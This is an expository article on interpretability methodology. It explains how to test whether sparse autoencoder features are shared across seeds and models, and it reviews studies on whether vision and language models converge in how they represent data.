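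The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises activity, so most latents stay at zero for most tokens. TopK SAEs instead keep only the $k$ largest activations. A typical SAE for Pythia-70M, a small language model whose layers are 512 units wide, has 32,768 latents, of which 32 are active at a time. To interpret a latent, researchers look at the text that activates it most strongly.

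Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the latents are the network's own features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations generated from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. When some directions were active much more often than others, as in real text, four types of SAE all explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, but the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all from among the most frequent directions. When every direction was equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9%, but another type, BatchTopK, found only three directions. Two SAEs can therefore miss the same features, or find different parts of the same set.

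### Turning pairs into a percentage

If two SAEs were trained on the same layer, their decoder directions lie in the same space, and an analyst can compare them by cosine similarity. The simplest rule gives each latent its nearest neighbour in the other SAE and counts a match if the cosine reaches a threshold $\theta$, often 0.7:

$$\text{match rate}=\frac1F\sum_{i=1}^{F}\mathbf 1\Big[\max_j\cos\big(d_i^{A},d_j^{B}\big)\ge\theta\Big],$$

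where $F$ is the number of latents in the first SAE. This is many-to-one matching, because several latents can have the same partner. One-to-one matching uses each latent only once. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine, and the analyst then discards pairs below the threshold.

Directions in two networks aren't comparable, so the analyst runs both networks on the same text and pairs latents whose activations correlate across tokens. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) used this method, which limited the study to models that divide text into the same tokens.

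### The best match expected by chance

With thousands of candidates, even an unrelated latent has a fairly close neighbour, just as searching many layers raises the best score. Suppose the second SAE has 16,384 random directions in 512 dimensions. The cosine between a given latent and any one of them averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{512}\approx 0.044$. The best of $N$ such cosines in $d$ dimensions averages at most about

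$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{d}}=\sqrt{\frac{2\times 9.70}{512}}\approx 0.19 .$$

A more exact calculation gives 0.18, so a best cosine of about 0.2 is no evidence of a shared feature. A cosine of 0.7 would be practically impossible by chance if the directions were spread evenly over all 512 dimensions. But if they filled only 20 dimensions, the best match for a random direction would have a 97% chance of having a cosine above 0.7.

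Crowding on that scale seems unlikely in practice. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated that the decoder directions of SAEs trained on GPT-2 effectively filled 59% to 81% of the available dimensions, depending on the group of latents.

Starting both SAEs from the same random weights can also produce high cosines. If two directions each keep a cosine of 0.85 with the same starting vector but otherwise move in unrelated ways, their cosine with each other is $0.85^2\approx 0.72$, which counts as a match. Paulo and Belrose (2025) report in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same random seed. They think this probably explains why other researchers found good matches between SAEs in adjacent layers.

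Chance matches are more of a problem for activation correlations because latents are inactive on most tokens. Suppose a latent fires on three of 30,000 tokens, and each of 32,768 unrelated candidates fires on three random tokens. The probability that a given candidate shares at least one token with the latent is about $3\times 3/30{,}000=0.0003$, so about ten candidates will. If every firing is equally strong, each of those ten has a correlation of about 0.33 with the latent. If activations instead varied like normal random numbers, the best correlation among all the candidates would average less than 0.03. Lan and colleagues used samples and SAEs of this size for their Pythia models.

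The shared text raises correlations further, because anything in each network that depends on which word is present will correlate.

### Single tokens, dense latents and repeated partners

Suppose each network has a latent that fires on every "the" and nothing else. The two latents correlate almost perfectly, but this shows only that both networks distinguish "the" from other words. Less similar latents can also correlate strongly. Suppose one latent fires on "the" and another fires on all determiners. If "the" makes up 5% of the text and 60% of the determiners, the correlation between the two latents is about 0.76. An analyst might count them as the same feature even though one represents a word and the other a grammatical category.

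Dense latents, which fire on a large share of tokens, raise a similar problem. Sun and Stolfo (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that these latents often reflect real properties of the model, such as position in the text or part of speech. When they removed the subspace the latents occupied and retrained the SAE, few new dense latents appeared, which suggests that they weren't an accident of training. But a real feature can still be a trivial shared feature. Two language models that track position will have correlated latents on any text, just as position links a language model to brain recordings. High density alone doesn't raise correlation, which subtracts each latent's average, but it does raise simple overlap. If two unrelated latents each fire on half the tokens, both fire on a third of the tokens where at least one does.

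Many-to-one matching can also count one feature many times. Suppose one SAE has a single latent that fires on every "the", while the other divides those occurrences equally among 40 latents, each for a different context. Each of the 40 correlates with the single latent at about 0.15, enough to pass the minimum of 0.1 that Lan and colleagues used in most of their experiments. Many-to-one matching would count 40 shared features, while one-to-one matching would count one.

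### SAEs trained twice on the same network

Before comparing two networks, it helps to know how well sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same network match each other. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order but different random starting weights. They used the Hungarian algorithm to pair latents across the two SAEs, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this definition, 42% of the latents were shared, compared with 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a larger model.

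Adding more SAEs reduced the unmatched share only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in each still had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these were still interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its cosine similarity with its assigned partner was about 0.10. A feature can therefore be missing from an SAE even if the network represents it.

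The match rate also depended on the settings, so a percentage reported without them is weak evidence about the networks. The rate fell as Paulo and Belrose increased the number of latents or the number active at once, and rose with longer training. SAEs trained with the activity penalty matched better than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies that used smaller SAEs with that penalty had found over 90% of latents shared between seeds on GPT-2.

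Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and measured how often each latent in one SAE reappeared in the others. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of them, though most reappeared in nearly all or almost none. The 75% isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because the network, the size of the SAEs and the matching rule all differed. However, Gerasimov and colleagues found that many-to-one and one-to-one matching produced almost the same set of matched latents, with an overlap of 0.978. Paulo and Belrose also found little difference between the two rules, so allowing several latents to share a match is mainly a concern when the SAEs come from different networks or have different sizes.

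The stable latents weren't the most trivial ones. They fired on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for unstable latents, and 32% of their automatic descriptions mentioned phrases, compared with 4.1%. Unstable latents responded more often to fragments of words, and "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable latents. Masking stable latents also damaged the model's predictions more than masking four times as many unstable ones. Gerasimov's results are therefore evidence that not every match between seeds is a common-word effect, although some stable latents did respond to single words.

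A low match rate doesn't prove that the networks differ, either. Although unstable latents rarely reappeared individually, together they occupied much the same subspace in every SAE. Suppose one SAE describes a four-dimensional subspace with the directions (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Another uses (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½). Every cosine between the two sets is 0.5 or −0.5, so the match rate is zero, but the two sets span the same space.

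### SAEs trained on random transformers

Stability across seeds still doesn't show that the network learned the features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether common measures of SAE quality could distinguish trained transformers from random ones. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on five versions of each:

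- the ordinary trained model
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix
- the same replacement, but keeping the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output)
- the model at its initial weights, before any training
- a control that kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random input vector each time it appeared

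A language model described what made 100 latents from each SAE fire, then used the descriptions to judge whether highlighted tokens were correct. The score was the AUC, where 0.5 is chance. In the larger models, the three random versions scored about as well as the trained one, while the control stayed near chance. Sixteen example latents from the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model scored between 0.63 and 0.99, and four control latents from its early layers scored between 0.46 and 0.57.

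Reconstruction quality was also similar. In a separate experiment on Pythia-70M, Lan and colleagues found that SAEs explained 70–82% of the variance in the trained model (75% on average) and 63–80% in a version with random weights but trained embeddings (71% on average).

One possible reason is that the input already has a sparse structure, which random weights preserve. If an input is $x=Dz$, where $z$ lists which features are active and the columns of $D$ are their directions, a random layer gives $Wx=(WD)z$, which changes the directions but not $z$. Heap and colleagues use this argument to explain why SAEs can find interpretable latents in random networks. Two random networks with different weights would have the same $z$, so if SAEs recovered it from both, their latents would correlate perfectly. Heap and colleagues also found signs in small simulations that random networks can make activity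 sparser, but they didn't determine which effect matters more in transformers.

The similarity between trained and random models had several exceptions. In the smallest models, the random versions had noticeably lower interpretability scores, which agrees with earlier work on one-layer transformers. Another earlier study found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess than from random ones. The latents also differed in kind. Heap and colleagues measured how widely a latent's activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

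$$H=-\sum_t q_t\log q_t,$$

where $q_t$ is the share of its activity that falls on token $t$. A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of zero. In trained models, entropy rose with depth. In random ones, it stayed low, because most latents responded to one or a few tokens. Only trained models had many latents that were both spread over different tokens and easy to describe accurately. Heap and colleagues therefore don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from training, only that a high average score isn't enough to show what they have learned.

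### Random directions inside the SAE

Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE instead of the language model. They trained SAEs on real activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B but restricted what the SAEs could learn. One version had fixed random decoder directions, and another had fixed random encoder weights. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table gives some results for Gemma.

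| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance (JumpReLU) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of descriptions (BatchTopK) | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | above 0.7 for about 30% of latents |
| Recognising a concept from one latent (BatchTopK) | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing one fact without changing others (BatchTopK) | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

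The soft-frozen version comes close to full training on most tests, but it isn't really random, because a cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room to learn. The fully frozen versions are much worse at reconstruction and somewhat worse at editing. They do nearly as well at recognising concepts, probably because among tens of thousands of latents, at least one will correlate with almost any concept. The experiment therefore shows that good scores don't require large changes in direction, but not that training the SAE makes no difference.

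Korznikov and colleagues didn't count matches, but their soft-frozen SAE shows a weakness of the usual threshold of 0.7. Each of its directions has a cosine of at least 0.8 with the random vector it started from. Every latent would count as the same feature as its random starting vector, even though the SAE had learned enough to reach nearly normal scores.

### Claims of shared feature spaces

Lan and colleagues proposed that even if individual latents differ between language models, corresponding latents are arranged in similar ways. This is a more cautious claim than that the models contain the same features. For example, if the "king" and "queen" latents are close together in one model, the corresponding latents should be close together in the other.

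To test this, they paired each latent with the latent in the other network whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. They dropped pairs that fired mainly on punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose top five tokens had no word in common, and pairs with repeated partners. Then they compared the decoder directions with SVCCA and RSA, using one row per latent instead of one per input. They shuffled the pairing to get a null distribution.

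The surviving latents had similar arrangements. The SVCCA score between a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for shuffled pairs. The RSA score was 0.195, compared with 0.0004. Both scores are far above chance, but they suggest that distances between latents match much less closely than directions do.

These scores describe only the latents that passed the filters, typically about 20% of the pairs and usually between 10% and 30%. In one comparison of two Llama models, only 7% passed. Filtering also changed the scores. In SAEs trained twice on a tiny one-layer model, removing latents that fired on full stops and padding raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94, while removing latents for randomly chosen tokens made no difference. Removing punctuation latents makes sense for a claim about concepts, but the scores are then little evidence about the whole feature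 space.

Lan and colleagues also tested groups of latents linked to particular topics. In one pair of Pythia layers, 24 latents for emotions scored 0.83, compared with an average of 0.15 when they shuffled the pairs within the group. All the shuffled latents concern emotions, so the topic alone can't explain the difference. In a pair of Gemma layers, 21 latents for countries scored 0.39, compared with 0.17 after shuffling, but this difference wasn't statistically significant ($p=0.07$). The average score after shuffling was higher for small groups than for large ones, so comparing the raw scores of different topics would be misleading.

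Lan and colleagues also compared SAEs from trained Pythia-70M with SAEs from a version with random weights. Similarity was very low, and only about 1% of pairs survived the filters. This is evidence that the similarity between trained models depends on learning. But comparing that 1% with the usual 20% exaggerates the effect, because these SAEs were trained on far less text than the public ones. Even between trained models, only about 2–4% of pairs from the team's own SAEs survived, so the fair comparison is between 1% and 2–4%. Comparing two random networks would also be useful, because it would show how many matches come from the text alone.

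### Controls for a match count

These controls can change how a count should be interpreted. In an invented example, a model has 10,000 latents, of which 4,000 fire mainly on one token and 6,000 fire more broadly. An analyst matches all the model's latents one-to-one, first with latents from a trained target and then with latents from a random network of the same design.

| Latents in the model | Total | Matched in trained target | Matched in random network |
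|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly one token | 4,000 | 3,200 | 2,800 |
| Broader | 6,000 | 1,300 | 100 |
| All | 10,000 | 4,500 | 2,900 |

Counted together, 45% of the features are shared, but the random network already matches 29%. Most of the single-token matches don't depend on training. The broader features are better evidence, since the trained target matches 22% of them and the random network fewer than 2%. Counting the two kinds separately therefore weakens the overall claim but strengthens the claim about broader features.

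The analyst can also give each latent a weight $w_i$ and compute $\sum_i w_i m_i/\sum_i w_i$, where $m_i$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. One option is to weight by rarity, with $w_i=-\log_2 p_i$ for a latent that fires on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens. A latent that fires on 5% of tokens then gets a weight of 4.3, and one that fires on 0.01% gets 13.3. But very rare latents are the most likely to match by coincidence, as in the example with three firings, so the analyst should require a minimum number of firings.

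Weighting by abstractness avoids that problem, but entropy alone isn't a good measure of abstractness. One latent from Heap's trained model responded to parts of surnames and had an entropy of 0.64. A latent from the control responded to no consistent input, yet had a similar entropy of 0.61. Their descriptions differed more, with the surname latent's scoring 0.90 and the control latent's 0.57. A latent should therefore get a high weight only if it fires on varied tokens and its description predicts when it fires.

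A restricted shuffle can test whether matches go beyond single tokens. For each token, such as "the", the analyst shuffles the target's activations among the places where that token appears. Latents that respond equally to every "the" keep their correlation, while latents that respond to its context lose theirs. Matches that also appear after shuffling can be explained by the tokens alone. Activations on a token that occurs only once stay in place, so this control needs a large sample of text.

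To find out how high the count could be, the analyst can train a second SAE on the model itself. If this SAE matches only 2,600 of the 6,000 broader latents, the target's 1,300 matches are half the number the model has with itself, which is a more useful comparison than 1,300 out of 6,000. The analyst can also train several SAEs on each network and compare only latents that reappear in most of them.

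The report should also cover the unmatched latents in both networks. If the target has 30,000 latents, the 4,500 matches are 45% of the model's latents but only 15% of the target's. Distinctive features on either side can lower the similarity, as in Tversky's models. The analyst should describe what the unmatched latents respond to and check whether they span similar subspaces. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) argues for comparing individual latents, groups of latents and whole dictionaries. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how many matched pairs have the same effect on the network's output, as well as how many have a high cosine similarity.

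## Applying the controls: do vision and language models converge?

Researchers have applied many of these controls to the disputed claim that, as vision and language models improve, they come to represent the world in the same way. Five studies published between 2024 and October 2026 examined many of the same models and reached different conclusions.

### The Platonic claim and its evidence

Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. It holds that neural networks trained on different data, for different tasks and in different modalities (kinds of data, such as images or text) are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of real things. A photograph and its caption are like two shadows of one event, so models that learn enough from either should develop similar representations.

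There were two main reasons to expect convergence. First, fewer representations work well enough for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks should narrow the possibilities. Second, if a best representation exists, larger networks are more likely to be able to reach it.

To test the idea, Huh and colleagues ran 1,024 images from Wikipedia through vision models and their captions through language models, treating each image and its caption as the same input. They used mKNN with $k=10$ to check how many of an image's ten nearest images were paired with one of its caption's ten nearest captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the higher its overlap with vision models.

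The overlap was small. DINOv2, a vision model trained only on images, and the language model OpenLLaMA had an overlap of 0.135, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.01 by chance. The case for convergence therefore depends on the upward trend. CLIP models, which learn from images paired with text, scored higher than other vision models, and fine-tuning them to classify photographs lowered their scores. Training on captions is an obvious way for a vision model to become similar to a language model, so the models trained only on images provide better evidence.

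The hypothesis is that networks become more alike and that they do so by modelling reality. A rising mKNN score supports only the first claim.

### What calibration removed

Gröger and colleagues repeated the test with the same images and captions, using all 204 pairings of 12 language models and 17 vision models. For each pairing, they reported the similarity score of the most similar pair of layers and calibrated it against shuffled inputs. They then correlated the scores with the language models' capability.

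For linear CKA, calibration lowered this correlation from 0.86 to 0.45, and for Procrustes from 0.89 to 0.39. For mKNN, it stayed near 0.85.

In an invented example, three language models of increasing size have raw CKA scores of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50 with a vision model, but their chance thresholds also rise, from 0.25 to 0.36 and 0.47. The calibrated scores are 0.07, 0.06 and 0.06, so they no longer rise with model size. The same models have raw mKNN scores of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14, with a chance threshold of 0.02 for all three. Their calibrated mKNN scores are 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12, which still rise with model size.

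The distances to those neighbours did not show the same agreement. A version of CKA that responds only to nearby inputs, but accounts for how near they are, showed no alignment after calibration. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods, meaning which inputs are close to which. They found the same pattern with video models, although neighbour overlap rose clearly only for the larger ones.

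They describe the Aristotelian hypothesis as a refinement of the Platonic one. Two models that agree on every distance must agree on every neighbour, so the Platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one, but not the reverse.

The evidence against global convergence is weaker than the names suggest. A correlation of 0.45 is still positive, and it measures how consistently a score rises rather than how steeply. Huh and colleagues had already seen only a weak trend with CKA, so the recalculation did not undermine their main evidence.

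### Why a larger sample is a finer test

*Back into Plato's Cave*, by Koepke and colleagues, questions the surviving mKNN result. It argues that with only 1,024 images, two models may pick the same neighbour because the collection has no closer match. If the collection contains only one other car, both models will choose it as the nearest neighbour of a car. In a larger collection, the vision model may choose a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model chooses a caption that mentions the same make.

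Suppose two systems both sort images into the same 100 equal-sized categories, but arrange the images within each category in unrelated ways. With 1,100 images, each image has ten others in its category. Those ten are its nearest neighbours in both systems, so mKNN with $k=10$ is 1. With 11,000 images, each has 109 others in its category. Its ten nearest neighbours in one system are unrelated to its ten nearest in the other, so the expected mKNN is 10/109, or about 0.09.

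| Images | Others in the same category | mKNN with $k=10$ | mKNN with $k$ growing in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 ($k=10$) |
| 11,000 | 109 | 0.09 | 0.92 ($k=100$) |
| 110,000 | 1,099 | 0.009 | 0.91 ($k=1{,}000$) |

The systems are the same in every row. With few images, ten neighbours fill a whole category, so the score measures whether the systems agree about categories. As the number of images grows, ten neighbours become a small part of a category, and the score measures agreement about detail. This depends on the ratio of $k$ to the number of inputs, so enlarging the sample while keeping $k$ fixed changes what the score measures.

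The effect doesn't depend on categories. Suppose one system places the other images at distances 1, 2, 3 and so on from a given photograph, and a second system's distances differ from these by up to 0.4. Both systems have the same ten nearest images. With a hundred times as many images, spaced 0.01 apart, the ten nearest all lie within 0.1, and differences of up to 0.4 can replace all ten. A falling score is therefore normal for two systems that match imperfectly.

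Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 original images as queries and searched for their neighbours in larger collections. For DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, the overlap at $k=10$ fell from 0.135 with 1,024 samples to 0.008 with 15 million. When $k$ was set to 1% of each collection, the overlap stayed stable. The 2024 test had also used about 1% of its collection, 10 neighbours out of 1,024, so it had measured agreement at a coarse scale.

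An overlap of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the chance level for ten neighbours among 15 million. But most of the remaining matches in the largest collections were near-duplicate images that the researchers had failed to remove. Pairs of models from the same modality kept overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 on the same enlarged collections. The fall in overlap between vision and language models is informative because two models can still have high overlap on the finer test.

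In *From Plato to Aristotle*, published in October 2026, Shi and colleagues measured the same effect on subsets of one image collection. As the subsets grew from 256 to 16,384 images, the median overlap at $k=10$ between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. On average, a tenfold increase in images left about 27% of that overlap, compared with 62% for pairs of vision models and 98% for language models that differed only in their random seed.

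In the example with 100 categories, a tenfold increase eventually cuts the overlap to 10%. Vision and language models lose agreement more slowly, so they probably share some structure finer than one set of broad categories. Shi and colleagues conjecture that the overlap falls towards zero when one model separates inputs that the other places arbitrarily close together. Two almost identical photographs with very different captions would be an example.

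Scale also affects whether better language models are more similar to vision models. On a million samples, Koepke and colleagues found that better language models no longer had higher overlap with DINOv2 at $k=10$, but they did when $k$ was 1% of the sample. Better language models therefore overlap more with vision models in broad neighbourhoods, with no detectable gain in fine ones.

They also tested whether the original trend predicted the alignment scores of newer models, in a set of 55 language models. On four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the trend line predicted the new models' alignment worse than guessing their average, with an $R^2$ between −1.75 and −0.58. On two measures closer to ordinary text prediction, the trend partly continued, with an $R^2$ of 0.30 and 0.49. The vision models were all versions of DINOv2, so the test doesn't show what would happen if both kinds of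 model improved together.

### Shared categories and missing detail

To find out what kind of structure vision and language models share, Koepke and colleagues used ImageNet, where every photograph has a category label. They gave a language model detailed captions of up to 500 words. They used the agreement between vision models as a ceiling for the agreement between vision and language models.

CKA between vision and language models reached 83–92% of this ceiling, while RSA reached only 51–58%. The strongest directions, which dominate CKA, were the ones the two kinds of model shared. With only the three strongest directions in each model, RSA was 0.75, and adding the weaker ones lowered it to 0.55. Models of the same modality agreed on the weaker directions, so these weren't just noise.

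Koepke and colleagues conclude that the modalities share broad categories but organise the details differently. They argue that this explains the results of Gröger and colleagues, because the "local" test with ten neighbours was actually coarse.

Their RSA results support this less clearly than the neighbour results do. When they averaged the images in each category and compared only the categories, the RSA score was 0.79, which is 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. When they compared images only with others in the same category, RSA reached 77–85% of the vision ceiling. By this measure, agreement within categories falls about as far short of the ceiling as agreement between categories. The gap is larger when all images are compared at once.

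The ceiling may also be too high. Two vision models receive the same pixels and two language models receive the same captions, so part of their agreement could come from shared inputs, which a vision model and a language model lack even when the caption is long. Longer captions raised the cross-modal scores, but the gain levelled off at 100 to 250 words. This suggests that missing information isn't the whole explanation for the lower cross-modal scores, though no caption contains everything in a photograph.

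Real images and captions also rarely match one to one, since many images can fit the same caption and many captions can fit the same image. When Koepke and colleagues added up to 12 generated images per caption, or 11 captions per image, mKNN fell even with $k$ at 1% of the sample. They treat this as a flaw in the measure. An image's nearest neighbour may now be another image for the same caption, while the caption's nearest neighbour belongs to a different image, so the score falls even if neither model has changed.

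*Many to Many Yet Convergent* (2025) reports a more favourable result for this kind of data. When people chose which of two images better matched a caption, their preferences also appeared in the similarities between vision and language models. Picking the better of two candidates is much easier than finding the same ten neighbours among millions, so both results can be correct.

### Links that span the whole data set

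mKNN is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, by Junwon You and colleagues, separates these two differences by adding a global measure that ignores distances.

The measure compares the two models' minimum spanning trees. A spanning tree joins all $n$ inputs with $n-1$ links, so that a path connects every pair, and the minimum spanning tree is the one with the shortest total length. The score is the share of links that the two trees have in common. You et al. treat the tree as a description of global structure because it has to connect distant clusters.

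After calibration, all 204 model pairs shared more links than expected by chance, and the score generally rose with model capability. The researchers concluded that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

However, every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Suppose a model places six images on a line, with A at 0, B at 1, C at 4, D at 5.5, E at 10 and F at 12. Three of the tree's five links (A–B, C–D and E–F) join nearest neighbours, and the other two (B–C and D–E) connect these pairs. Suppose the target places the images in the order B, A, F, E, C, D, keeping the distance within each pair but leaving gaps of 3 and 4 between the pairs. The three nearest-neighbour links remain, but the links between pairs are now A–F and E–C. The trees share three of their five links, for a score of 0.6, although the systems agree only on nearest neighbours.

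Shi and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models. The tree score therefore mostly measures the same thing as mKNN with $k=1$, which helps explain the rank correlation of 0.968 that You and colleagues found between their tree scores and mKNN.

Nearest-neighbour links made up 88% of the shared links, but they also made up 84–85% of each model's tree, so shared links were only slightly more local than links in general. In at least 93% of pairs, the models shared more bridges than expected by chance, so some agreement extends beyond nearest neighbours. It is unclear whether this agreement grows with model size. In the BLOOMZ family of language models, the trend in shared bridges was 0.57, which wasn't statistically significant.

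The other half of the spanning-tree study added distances. You and colleagues kept the same neighbours and links but gave each shared one a weight of

$$w=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lvert\log \tilde d_X-\log \tilde d_Y\rvert}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\tilde d_X$ and $\tilde d_Y$ are its rescaled lengths in the two models and $\tau$ sets how closely they must agree. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 with $\tau=1$, 0.39 with $\tau=0.1$, and less than 0.0001 with $\tau=0.01$.

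As $\tau$ decreased, the local and global scores fell together. At $\tau=0.1$, neighbour overlap fell to 39% of its original value and tree overlap to 35%. At $\tau=0.01$, both were below 6%. Such a fall is unavoidable, since the strictest settings reject differences of a few per cent that two good vision models might also show. The rise in scores with capability also flattened, which is a more useful finding. It suggests that as models improve, their agreement about which inputs belong together grows more than their agreement about how far apart those inputs are.

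### Criteria of different strength

Shi and colleagues argue that much of the conflict comes from the studies using tests of different strength. They call one test stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first must also pass the second. Agreement on all distances is stronger than agreement on the order of those distances, which is stronger than agreement on the $k$ nearest neighbours.

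Three images, A, B and C, could have distances of 1 (A–B), 2 (A–C) and 3 (B–C) in the model, and 1, 10 and 10.5 in the target. The distances have the same order in both systems, so the nearest neighbours and spanning trees are also the same. But A and B are much closer, relative to C, in the target. The two systems therefore pass every test based on order but fail a strict test of distances.

Some tests can't be ranked against each other, because a pair of models can share all its spanning-tree links but not its sets of ten neighbours, or the reverse. Such a partial ranking is called a lattice if any two tests can also be combined into a stronger or weaker one. The Lattice Representation Hypothesis says that the whole set of tests two models pass describes what they share, and that studies disagree because they applied tests at different points in the lattice. The Platonic hypothesis, taken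 literally, belongs at the top, with the strongest tests, since its idealised models agree on all distances. Its main evidence comes from neighbour overlap, a weaker test near the bottom.

Vision and language models differ in how they order distances as well as in how they stretch them. Shi and colleagues tested whether the models order all distances alike and only stretch them differently, as in the three-image example, which would be a simple way to reconcile the results. After they allowed for a straight-line relation between the two sets of squared distances, the best order-preserving curve explained at most about 0.1% more of the discrepancy.

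Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) offer another explanation in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. They assume that each input has a few attributes, that every model gives each attribute its own direction, and that models differ in how strongly they express the attributes. Suppose one picture shows a dog on grass, another a dog on a beach, and a third a car in a city. In one model, the "dog" attribute has a strength of 0.9, so the similarity between the dog pictures is $0.9^2=0.81$. In another model, its strength is 0.6 and the similarity is 0.36. If the directions are perpendicular, neither dog picture has any similarity to the car picture. The dog pictures are therefore each other's nearest neighbours in both models, even though the similarity between them differs.

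Bangachev and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a range of models and found that the sparse features often aligned better across modalities than the original activations did. They also found that language models and text-embedding models agreed more about common words than rare ones, which they attribute to noise in what models learn from few examples. Changing the inputs can therefore raise or lower an alignment score even when the models stay the same.

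They also doubt Gröger and colleagues' argument, based on calculations with random matrices, that chance explains why wider models have higher CKA. Real activations are highly structured, and a wider layer has more room to keep attributes separate, which could make the models' similarities genuinely closer. This is a fair objection to modeling real networks as random matrices, but it doesn't undermine the shuffling procedure, which uses the networks' own activations.

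### Calibrating the best of many layers

A more damaging criticism is that when the procedure searches over layers, it puts the shuffled comparisons through the same search, so the threshold depends on whichever layers have the highest chance level. For CKA, these may not be the layers that gave the best real score.

The following example uses invented numbers to compare two language models with the same vision model. Each language model has two layers, and for simplicity the threshold equals the highest chance level.

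| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, CKA | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Layer 1, chance level | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Layer 2, CKA | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Layer 2, chance level | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Best CKA, calibrated | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Layer 1 alone, calibrated | 0.37 | 0.43 |

Layer 1 has the best score in both language models, and it is more similar to the vision model in the larger one. But layer 2 sets the threshold, which rises from 0.20 in the smaller model to 0.35 in the larger. Calibrating the best score therefore reverses the trend, although nothing about layer 1 justifies the reversal.

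Shi and colleagues found this pattern in several families of real models. The table shows the rank correlation between a language model's size and its best CKA score, averaged over vision models.

| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In the first three families, the highest chance level rose at least as fast as the raw score. In Pythia, the raw score rose faster and the trend remained, contrary to the researchers' preregistered prediction. Calibration changed the trends by no more than 0.06 for mKNN, whose chance level is the same in every layer, and for CKA with its bias removed by formula.

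With CKA calibrated at a fixed layer, either the middle or the last, the trend kept its original sign in all four families. Gröger and colleagues may therefore have lost the trend because they calibrated the maximum across layers, and global convergence remains possible.

This evidence is also limited because LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA each contributed only three sizes, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. Keeping the same sign is a weak requirement, since a strong trend could become faint and still meet it.

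Calibrating a maximum is still a valid way to test whether any pair of layers is more similar than chance, but using the rescaled score to compare models of different sizes is a problem. For that comparison, it is safer to fix the layers in advance or use a measure whose chance level doesn't vary between layers.

Even the rise in neighbour overlap that survived calibration can depend on how the activations are prepared. The original procedure limits extreme activation values before comparing models. With that step, the trends at BLOOMZ's middle layer were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mKNN, after subtracting the chance level. When Shi and colleagues only rescaled each activation vector to length 1, the trends became −1.00 and −0.92. These figures come from one layer in one model family.

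### Disagreements about facts and about convergence

| Study | What it compared | What it controlled | What it may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huh and colleagues | Ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 image–caption pairs | The images and captions given to each model | Better language models share more broad neighbourhoods with vision models |
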